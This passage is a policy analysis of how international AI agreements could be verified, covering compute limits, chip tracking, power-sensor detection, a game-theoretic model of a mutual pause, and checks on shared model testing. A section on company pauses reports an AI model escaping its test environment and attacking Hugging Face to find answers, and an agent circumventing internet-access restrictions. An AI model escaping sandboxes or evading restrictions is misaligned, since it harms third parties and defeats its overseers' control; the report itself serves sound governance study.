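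They conclude that as dangerous models come to need less computing power, finding hidden chips will be the first of the three problems to become unmanageable. The other two get more expensive, but inspectors still know where to look. This seems right for detecting buildings, but it may not hold for detection through whistleblowers. A site with 100 chips needs few staff, so fewer people could report it, but a country using many such sites for one training run would have to involve more people in the secret.

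Registering every new chip also limits the damage that hidden older chips can do. The hidden stock can't grow, and it falls further behind as monitored chips improve. It can still perform as many operations as before, so a secret project that relies on it becomes weaker relative to its rivals but can still exceed a fixed limit on operations.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, so a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations might exclude a dangerous kind of model this year and permit it three years later. In a 2024 paper, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

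The parties would have to lower the limit to keep excluding the same models. The table shows the limit they would need after three years, how many H100s could finish a run of that size in a year at full speed, and how many inspectors Shavit's method would need if the world had 10 million H100s.

| | Limit (operations) | H100s needed for a one-year run | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10<sup>25</sup> | 317 | 76 |
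| After three years, halving every 14 months | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 53 | 450 |
| After three years, halving every 8 months | 4.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 14 | 1,700 |
| After three years, halving every 5 months | 6.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2 | 11,000 |

Even today's limit is too low for satellites to be much help, because a site with 317 chips is far smaller than those they reliably find. A site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year, so satellites are best suited to enforcing limits around that level or higher. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and satellites are suited to enforcing only those at the top of that range.

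Faster chips have a similar effect to better algorithms. If chips are three times as fast as an H100, a forbidden run takes a third as many, so inspectors need to check three times as many chips to find one that was used in the run.

A lower limit also burdens the people it covers. A limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations affects a small number of developers, but one of 4.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> could reach university departments and medium-sized companies. The strictest proposal would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. Monitoring more sites means more false alarms and more secrets at risk. These burdens make compliance less valuable, so inspectors would also have to catch a larger share of violations to deter cheating.

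The trend may not continue under an agreement. Ho and colleagues used models released up to 2023, a period when nothing restricted the experiments that led to better algorithms. Many of those experiments need a lot of computing power, so a limit on chips might also slow the algorithmic progress that weakens the limit. A limit on individual training runs would slow that progress less, since developers can learn a great deal from experiments below the limit. It would also give them more reason to look for efficient methods, so drafters should probably plan to revise it every year.

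### What engineers have tested

Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that many of the technologies they described did not exist yet or had not faced a serious attack. Sensors have advanced the most since then. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, trained a program to recognise what a chip is doing from measurements of the electric current it draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that their program was right 97 percent of the time, even with types of model it had not seen before. Its detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 percent against one kind of disguised training, but a second test raised it to at least 98 percent.

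Kimpson tried an approach that doesn't require examples of forbidden work. He clamped a sensor to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, such as answering requests or standing idle. A program raised an alarm whenever the current looked different from those recordings. It caught all 188 episodes of training he had mixed in with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

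At a rate of one false alarm per chip in a working day, a data centre with 10,000 such chips would have over 1,100 an hour, though a single false alarm is too little evidence for estimating a rate. Inspectors could ignore alarms from single chips and respond only when many chips raise one together, as they would during a large training run. This would work only if false alarms on different chips were unrelated.

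Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards, and he did not test an operator who adjusted a disguise to beat the detector. His method also depends on the recordings of permitted work. Incomplete recordings usually make the monitor raise constant alarms, which inspectors would notice, but some faulty recordings make it miss training without raising any alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely. Meters that measure only a site's power are much less informative. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that such a meter, even combined with declarations, gives only a loose upper limit on how much hidden work a site could be doing.

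Companies already use software that reports where chips are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5 percent of the number Epoch counted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in early November 2026 that the software was mostly voluntary and that Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data. At the end of the month, Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use the software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date. The software can also confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine, but only for the two newest generations.

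The table gives the state of the main methods in late 2026.

| Method | State |
|---|---|
| Site visits and serial-number checks | Export authorities use them |
| Location from reply times | Commercial software exists, but a hostile state might defeat it |
| Current sensors | Researchers have tested them on individual chips |
| Network taps | Researchers have published designs |
| Snapshots, transcripts and partial re-running | Researchers have published protocols, but recognising false records remained an open problem in 2025 |
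| Slow outside connections for groups of chips | Only a proposal, though Scher and Thiergart expect it to need only minor changes to existing technology |
| Tamper-proof cases with their own monitoring processor | Only a proposal, which would take one to two years to develop and another to produce and install |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Governments could start with little preparation |

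Some of these methods are only partial solutions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a network tap that records everything entering or leaving a data centre. The tap would make it harder to take a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not directly prevent the training.

For the next few years, an agreement would have to rely mainly on visits, cameras, records and people. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often replace technology that isn't ready. But it also lets inspectors see more, which is what rival governments are most reluctant to allow.

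### Laws on location and reporting

Existing laws require companies to report some facts that an agreement would need, but governments wrote those laws for other purposes. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the developers count the operations themselves.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's rule on foreign data centres took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company from China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard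 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at full speed for a year, 750 H100s would perform 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than twice the limit in the example, though real training runs use only part of a chip's top speed.

The rule relies on paperwork and requires suppliers to find out who owns a data centre's customers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Investigators could try to disprove a false answer, as they could a false declaration.

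The rule adds some reporting requirements and removes others. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that companies headquartered in the United States can send chips to their sites in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a licence if they report every month. The rule also abolished a programme for approved foreign data centres, whose members, according to Avellar and Grunewald, had to keep inventories of their chips and report twice a year.

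A broader requirement was close to becoming law in early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The act would oblige the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. The chip industry's association had called such tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, according to a congressman quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia representatives told him they could do it.

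The Chip Security Act may allow inspections that owners can predict. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gave the department up to a year to act and let it choose "periodic" visits as the tracking method.

The US Senate has also passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reported in May 2026 that whistleblowers would receive 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, and that the bill still needed House approval. The reward could encourage people to report chips missing from every official list, but only where American export law applies. An engineer at a secret Chinese government site would risk far more than an employee of a trading company, and there would be no fine from which to pay the reward.

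## Verifying a pause in development

A limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations per training run lets a laboratory train small models, so inspectors only have to look for runs above the limit. A pause also bans small runs if they make models more capable. Finding one forbidden run is enough to prove a violation, but finding none is only weak evidence that the laboratory has complied. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the challenges of checking AI agreements.

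The data centre in the earlier example has 10,000 chips and cannot account for 100,000 chip-hours in a month. Those hours would cover at most 4 percent of a training run at the limit, so they matter only if many centres have similar gaps. Under a pause, the same hours would be enough for 100 experiments of 1,000 chip-hours each, and one of them might produce a better training method.

A laboratory could hide banned work within the work that a pause permits. Gan assumes that a laboratory at full speed puts half of its compute into making models more capable and 5 percent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. In one version of the pause, the capability half moves to safety research. More than half of the chips would then run experiments on models, all supposedly allowed. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and more useful, and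 a power meter can't show which result the laboratory wanted.

A developer can also hide training among the computation it uses to serve customers. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by producing huge numbers of answers that a program then grades. Much of that computation produces sensor readings similar to those from a model answering customers.

### What Plan A proposes

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed AI forecasts, published a plan for such a pause in July 2026. The group's announcement, *ai 2040 plan a*, calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035, when AI systems match the best human experts, and resume in 2040. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the first step is a temporary halt to all new training runs, which inspectors would probably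 enforce by confirming that chips run only finished models.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may enter. The plan estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The monitoring equipment for the licensed centres doesn't exist yet and would take one or two years to prepare.

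Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the plan uses separate data centres for serving customers and training models. Those that serve customers keep their data private, while those that train models publish logs of everything they do, including the training methods. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly audits because a laboratory could race ahead for a month after the auditors left.

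This separation is probably the plan's best answer to the problem of proving a negative. A customer site only has to show that it isn't doing any training, and a training site has no secret experiments for inspectors to look for. But somebody still has to decide which of the published experiments to forbid, and inspectors can't settle that by establishing what a company did. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* includes a case from the scenario in which a company thinks it can build AI that keeps learning on the job. Other companies notice quickly because the research is public. The method would be worth a lot of money, but it would undermine safety assessments that depend on studying a model before release, and it would help any hidden project.

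Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that a country that hid the remaining 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who expects a tiny hidden project to reach superintelligence within two years should expect the largest open projects, if unrestrained, to get there in months. This is a good reason to prefer the agreement to a race, though a government that signed could still lose to a hidden project.

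The plan also covers what happens if the agreement collapses. Chips would keep accumulating during the agreement, so a resumed race would be faster than the one before the pause. Each country could therefore disable the other's new data centres, either through switches built into the chips or because the centres are in third countries. Kokotajlo's example is American centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The authors estimate a 5 to 20 percent chance that anything like Plan A happens.

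### How Gan builds the payoffs

Gan uses Plan A to test whether two governments would keep such an agreement voluntarily. The four payoffs used so far come from a few assumptions about what each government values. *Y* is the value of surviving, and *Z* is the additional value of controlling how AI develops. In a contested race, a country expects a share *χ* of that control. Developing AI costs *c*, and pausing costs *d*. The chance of catastrophe is *p*<sub>0</sub>, *p*<sub>1</sub> or *p*<sub>2</sub>, depending on how many countries advance. The payoffs are then:

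- mutual compliance: *C = (1 − p<sub>0</sub>)(Y + χZ) − d*
- its own breakout: *T = (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(Y + Z) − c*
- an open race: *R = (1 − p<sub>2</sub>)(Y + χZ) − c*
- waiting while the rival advances: *S = (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)Y − d*

Gan sets *Y* at 1, *Z* at 4, *χ* at one half, *c* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.2, with catastrophe risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent. In a race, a country has a 60 percent chance of surviving with something worth 3 and spends 0.8 on development, so its expected payoff is 1.0. Mutual compliance is worth 1.5 more than a race. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of the difference and lower spending for 0.6.

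### When a country would really restart

The threat that deters cheating is that the other country will restart its own program. A government that has just discovered a violation will do so only if racing is better than waiting, which requires

*(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)χZ > (c − d) + (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)Y*.

The left side is the share of control that the country recovers by racing, weighted by its chance of surviving. The right side consists of the extra cost of development and the extra danger to everything else the country values. With Gan's numbers, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so the country restarts development.

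A more dangerous race makes the threat less believable. If the chance of catastrophe in a race were above about 53 percent instead of 40, the injured country would rather let the cheater win than race. Even perfect monitoring would not deter a cheater that foresaw this.

### The least monitoring that deters and the most that countries will pay

A detection probability of 32 percent is enough to deter a breakout with these payoffs. Gan adds the time that inspectors have to reach it. The *response window*, *w*, is the number of months in which an answer to a secret violation still restores the other side's position. Monitoring has an intensity *m*, the average number of times a month that it would expose a violation in progress. The chance of exposure within the window is 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>, so cheating doesn't pay if

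*m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w*.

In the example, the logarithm is 0.383, so a 12-month window requires an intensity of 0.032 a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation, but would have a 32 percent chance of finding it in the first 12.

Monitoring also costs something, and a country will join only if the cost is no more than it gains from the agreement. If each unit of intensity costs *η*, this means

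*m ≤ (C − R) / η*.

Gan sets *η* at 27, so neither country will pay for a monitoring intensity above 0.056, or one finding every 18 months on average. The two countries can cooperate as long as deterrence requires no more than this intensity. It requires exactly this intensity when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is any shorter, deterrence costs more than the pause is worth.

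At these costs, the most expensive monitoring both countries would accept has only a 49 percent chance of exposing a breakout in time, even at the start of the pause. Raising that chance to 90 percent would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

In the main example, one country is six months behind the other. If the leader stopped, Gan has the follower catching up in 12 months, rather than the six it would take at a constant speed. The follower slows down because much of its speed comes from *diffusion*, which means learning from the leader's work. As it gets closer, there is less left to learn, and it has to rely on its own slower research.

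Suppose the follower's own research closes a fixed amount *a* of the gap each month, diffusion closes a fixed share *δ* of whatever gap remains, and the gap starts at *G*. The follower then catches up with a halted leader in

*ln(1 + δG/a) / δ* months.

Gan's full calculation also allows for research speeding up over time. In this calculation, diffusion closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month and initially accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress.

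During a pause that both countries respect, neither improves its models, so the gap doesn't change, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a secret program launched a year later would do its own research twice as fast. The follower's catch-up time therefore falls during the pause.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Intensity needed to deter | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs |
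|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The last column has to stay at or above 1.0, the payoff from the race. The catch-up time passes the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the countries would refuse to pay for the inspections.

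A treaty that guaranteed detection of any violation within a year would therefore be adequate on the day it began but too slow later. If the follower cheated in month 12, it would catch up in 8.6 months, so detection after ten months would meet the treaty's standard but come too late. The standard would have to tighten as the pause went on, or the countries would have to restart development earlier.

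### What would make the pause last longer

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| The leader needs a month to restart | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
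| Both countries do equal safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost to the end of the 36-month pause that Gan considers. After month 31.8, the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never sign, because the follower needs only 12 months to catch up at the outset.

Gan considers a case in which the follower does as much safety research as the leader while both comply. In his simulation, this reduces the chance of catastrophe in a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same reduction to the 10 percent risk in the game raises the payoff for complying from 2.5 to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and each country will pay more for monitoring. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the follower was doing the research, but a laboratory can more easily prove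 that it did something than that it did nothing. Even if this checking raised the price of monitoring by up to 27 percent, the agreement would still last longer than in the main example.

Plan A's main pause lasts five years. After four years, by Gan's equations, the follower would need only about two months to catch up, and monitoring would have to cost less than a third of what he assumes. Monitoring may be that cheap. 80,000 Hours puts the initial monitoring hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and the added cost of a new data centre at 0.1 to 1 percent, whereas in Gan's example monitoring uses up more than half the gain from cooperation at the start. However, neither figure includes the harm from secrets that inspections might reveal, which may be greater.

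Gan also assumes that the follower can cheat with its whole research program, whereas under Plan A it could use only the chips that auditors had failed to trace. Under Gan's square-root rule, a program with 1.5 percent of the usual chips would do its own research at about 12 percent of the usual speed and need roughly 33 months to catch up. If auditors registered every new chip, the hidden stock couldn't grow, so the catch-up time would hardly shrink during the pause. Tracing chips may therefore help sustain a long pause more than cheaper inspections would. The calculation is probably too reassuring, because in Gan's equations a small program learns from the leader as fast as a large one does.

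Chip tracing can't stop a country from expelling the auditors and openly restarting with everything it has built. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* quotes Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan adds "dry tinder", meaning compute that governments could quickly switch to capability research if the agreement failed. The same page considers slowing AI mainly by limiting compute, which would also be easier to enforce. In Gan's model, growth in compute shortens the response window, so limiting compute would keep the window from shrinking. But the limit would give up much of the economic growth that Plan A uses to make the slowdown attractive.

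### When the rivals are nearly equal

A follower with more compute of its own depends less on the leader, and its progress doesn't slow as it catches up. The table keeps the gap at six months and increases the follower's own research speed, expressed as a share of the leader's.

| Follower's own research speed | Share of its progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
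|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 | Never |
| 100% | 0% | 4.4 | Never |

Deterring the follower in the last row takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, even that agreement could begin.

If the two countries have equally good models, a cheater is ahead from the first day, so whether they can cooperate depends on how large a lead would decide the contest. Suppose a lead is decisive once it equals the progress that a country at full speed would make in the first 12 months after AI automates the programming side of AI research. Cooperation is then possible until month 12.4. If six months of such progress is enough, cooperation is never possible.

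Even with equal models, the leader and the follower may expect unequal shares of control in a contested race. If the leader expected 55 percent, the follower would gain less from the pause and have more reason to cheat, and cooperation would end at month 10.8. If the leader expected 45 percent, the pause could last until month 25.7.

This is awkward for Plan A, which lets other companies and countries catch up so that nobody holds a monopoly. By 2035 the United States and China might have nearly equal models, and each would have less time to respond to a breakout than a clear leader would. The power to disable the other side's new data centres might compensate for this if a government could use it within weeks.

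### How much does the follower depend on the leader?

The 81 percent is an estimate, not a measurement. Gan derives it from the AI Futures Project's judgment that the follower is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up with a halted leader. A simpler version of the calculation gives 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

ChinaTalk uses different evidence to estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American help, instead of six to seven. It starts from an IFP calculation that the leading American laboratories, with about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, should be about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories close about half of that gap through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese laboratories gain slightly more than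 that from being behind, partly because they can also wait for training data to become cheaper.

In both accounts China relies heavily on American work, but they imply different lengths of pause. The research speed of Gan's follower corresponds to only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. ChinaTalk's figure of a sixteenth is about 6 percent, which under the square-root rule would give a research speed of 25 percent of the leader's, close to the second row of the table. If that figure is right, Gan's model would support a pause of about eight months instead of 19. This comparison is rough, since talent and data also affect research speed.

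American companies are trying to make their models harder to copy. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that measures including hiding its models' reasoning have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though Anthropic expects them to find workarounds. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. That would give the leader more time to respond to a breakout, provided the follower didn't build up its own research in response.

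Gan's simulations partly support ChinaTalk's view that the United States could slow down without an agreement. In them, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race at full speed. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months while doing safety research, and to 27 percent if both countries pause for that long. An agreement mainly helps by allowing a longer pause, because the follower would overtake a leader that stopped alone for more than 12 months. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3 percent.

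These low figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes developing its most advanced AI, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. If the other country's program stays dangerous until it finishes too, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is still 79 percent.

### If the race is as dangerous as the scenario assumes

The risk of catastrophe is 40 percent in the game but 80 percent in the simulations. Gan explains that the game uses the stakes as governments perceive them. When he solves the game with the simulated risks instead, the agreement can't begin immediately. At first a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart development isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower.

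Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. A government would therefore have to keep its promise for about half a year before the agreement gave its rival a reason to keep its own.

A milder forecast doesn't help much. If development at full speed carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the leader would restart from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth less to both countries. They would pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring were half the price. The agreement therefore needs a race to be dangerous enough that both countries will pay to avoid it, but not so dangerous that the threat of starting one isn't credible.

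### How far to trust the dates

All the dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and he says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control. The direction of the results is more reliable. If AI progress is slower, so that the most dangerous stage of development takes 36 months instead of 18, the last possible month moves only from 18.9 to 19.1. In every case he tries where the countries have any time to respond at the start, the catch-up time shrinks during the pause.

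Gan assumes that every finding is true and that both sides see it. If inspectors instead have a 5 percent chance of wrongly accusing a compliant country, and that country then returns to the race, the critical window rises from 6.9 to about 8.2 months, and cooperation ends at around month 13. If the evidence were secret, a government might also be unable to show why it had restarted development.

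The model also treats each review of the agreement as a separate game, so governments can't renew it, renegotiate it or build up a record of compliance. Repeated dealings could make cooperation easier, but a government that expected to be forgiven for cheating would be harder to deter.

Racing also remains an equilibrium when monitoring is affordable and sufficient, so a treaty with good inspections could fail at the start if neither side expected the other to comply.

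### Companies that paused on their own

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, an OpenAI model being tested on hacking broke out of its test environment in July and attacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare them for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

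OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the pause covered other training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models.

An outsider would have struggled to verify the August pauses, because a company can visibly delay a release and still keep training. The pauses also covered categories such as "higher-risk" environments, so an inspector would have needed the company's own definitions to know which runs should have stopped. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, write that companies don't have to disclose the vast majority of information about how they automate AI research. The FRONTIER Act, a bill they describe, would require companies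 to report confidentially to the US government on the risks of models they use internally, and to give notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Officials would learn more about why a company might pause, but the reports would not prove that it had paused.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models improve, used to commit the company to stopping development if safeguards were inadequate. A new version dropped that commitment in February. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

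The change fits the incentives in Gan's model, where a country loses little by pausing if it has a long lead but risks being overtaken if a rival is close behind. But competitors can't easily verify the size of Anthropic's lead, so they can't tell when the remaining commitment applies. The original promise wasn't enforceable either, since Anthropic could rewrite it without forfeiting a deposit or asking anyone's consent.

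In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators with access to training schedules and chip records could confirm a pause far better than the public can. A rival government would still want some say in choosing them.

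## Verifying shared testing of AI models

Two governments that won't limit or pause development may still agree to test their models and show each other the results. Suppose a Chinese laboratory reports that its new model broke into a well-defended computer network in only 3 percent of attempts. The American government can rely on that figure only if four claims are true:

- The model that took the test is the one the laboratory uses.
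- The laboratory ran the test as it said it did.
- It reported every result and changed none of them.
- The test measures the danger that worries the two governments.

A laboratory with a dangerous model can mislead its rival with a false claim about which model ran, what it was asked or how it scored. Secure hardware, cryptography and repeat tests can help to verify these claims, but they can't show that the test was good.

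### Is it the same model?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes running tests in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The procedure has four steps:

1. Both sides approve the program that will run the test.
2. The developer loads the model and the tester loads the questions, both in encrypted form.
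3. The processor runs the test and calculates a hash of the model's weights and code. As with the training snapshots, any change to the model gives a different hash.
4. The processor signs the hash with a secret key, and an inspector compares it with the hashes signed by the chips that serve the model to users.

If the hashes match, the same model ran in both places, and neither side has seen the other's secrets.

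In a 2024 benchmark, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the protection slowed typical language-model queries on an Nvidia H100 by less than 7 percent. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that Nvidia's version worked on only one H100 at a time, too few for a large model. Its security is also doubtful, because they noted that Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks. They thought the method might need another one to four years of work.

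Nvidia has since extended the protection to groups of chips. But in October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. With those keys, they could make an unprotected Nvidia chip appear to be protected. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a laboratory has when it tests a model in its own data centre. The two sides could use a data centre that both trust, but the tester would then find it harder to confirm that the laboratory had brought the right model.

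Requiring hashes to match is also strict, because developers often change a model between the outside test and the release. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure record of every change, which could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. But even a slightly changed model may behave differently. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than $0.20.

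A laboratory could also submit one model honestly and keep a better one secret. Scher and Thiergart think intelligence agencies could often notice the better model's effects, for example if it began to replace large numbers of workers. They say its use for AI research or hacking would be hard to detect, and those are probably the uses that would worry a rival most.

### Can the rival trust the score?

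The developer could also prove the score mathematically, without asking anyone to trust a chip. A zero-knowledge proof, like the one for warheads, could let it keep the weights secret while showing that a model with a particular hash gave a particular answer.

This is difficult because it takes so much computing. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang took just under 15 minutes to prove an answer from a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) on one Nvidia A100 chip. At full speed, the same chip could do the model's own calculations in a fraction of a second. Some openly published models now have about a trillion parameters. If the work grows in proportion to size, proving one of their answers would take about 19 hours, and proving a test of 1,000 answers would occupy 100 chips for eight days.

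A government could afford that. But the 2024 result covered a text of roughly 2,000 tokens (word fragments), and a model trying to break into a network may produce a million. Proving 1,000 attempts of that length would occupy about 1,100 chips for a year. These rough estimates will fall with better methods and faster chips, and may be lower for the many large models that use only some of their parameters for each token. For now, secure hardware is more practical for long tests, and a developer could add proofs for a few answers that the tester picks at random.

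A much simpler check is to repeat some of the tests. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of success at each of 200 tasks. The scores from two honest runs will differ by more than 9 percentage points only about one time in twenty. If the developer reported 10 percent and the tester gets 30, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. When a model is already on sale, the tester can repeat the test through the service customers use, which also helps show that the developer submitted the right model.

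A developer can mislead a rival with accurate scores by running a test repeatedly in private and showing only the passes. Suppose a dangerous model passes an unreliable test 30 percent of the time. A developer that runs the test five times has an 83 percent chance of at least one pass. To prevent this, the agreement could require developers to register each test before running it and to report every result.

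Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a less demanding arrangement with the US government's AI Safety Institute. Developers could have Scale, a private company, test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the government. Officials could treat silence as a sign of a bad result if they knew who had taken the test, but otherwise they couldn't distinguish a developer that withheld a failing result from one that never took the test.

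### What happens when polluters pay their auditors

All these checks depend on a tester who wants to find the truth. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied testers who had good reasons not to. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported it to the regulator. The factories chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

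The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered 473 plants. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
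- In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how closely the readings matched the engineers' readings. It ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracted less attention than an excellent one. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings were false passes.

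The new rules made false passes about 80 percent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones. This is strong evidence that the incentives, rather than the auditors' character, made the difference.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so a plant just above them had less to fear from an honest report. The average also depends partly on a few extreme readings, which Duflo and colleagues consider genuine. Capping those readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14.

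The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because the treated plants got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests this rule helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue the rules depend on one another. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat checks.

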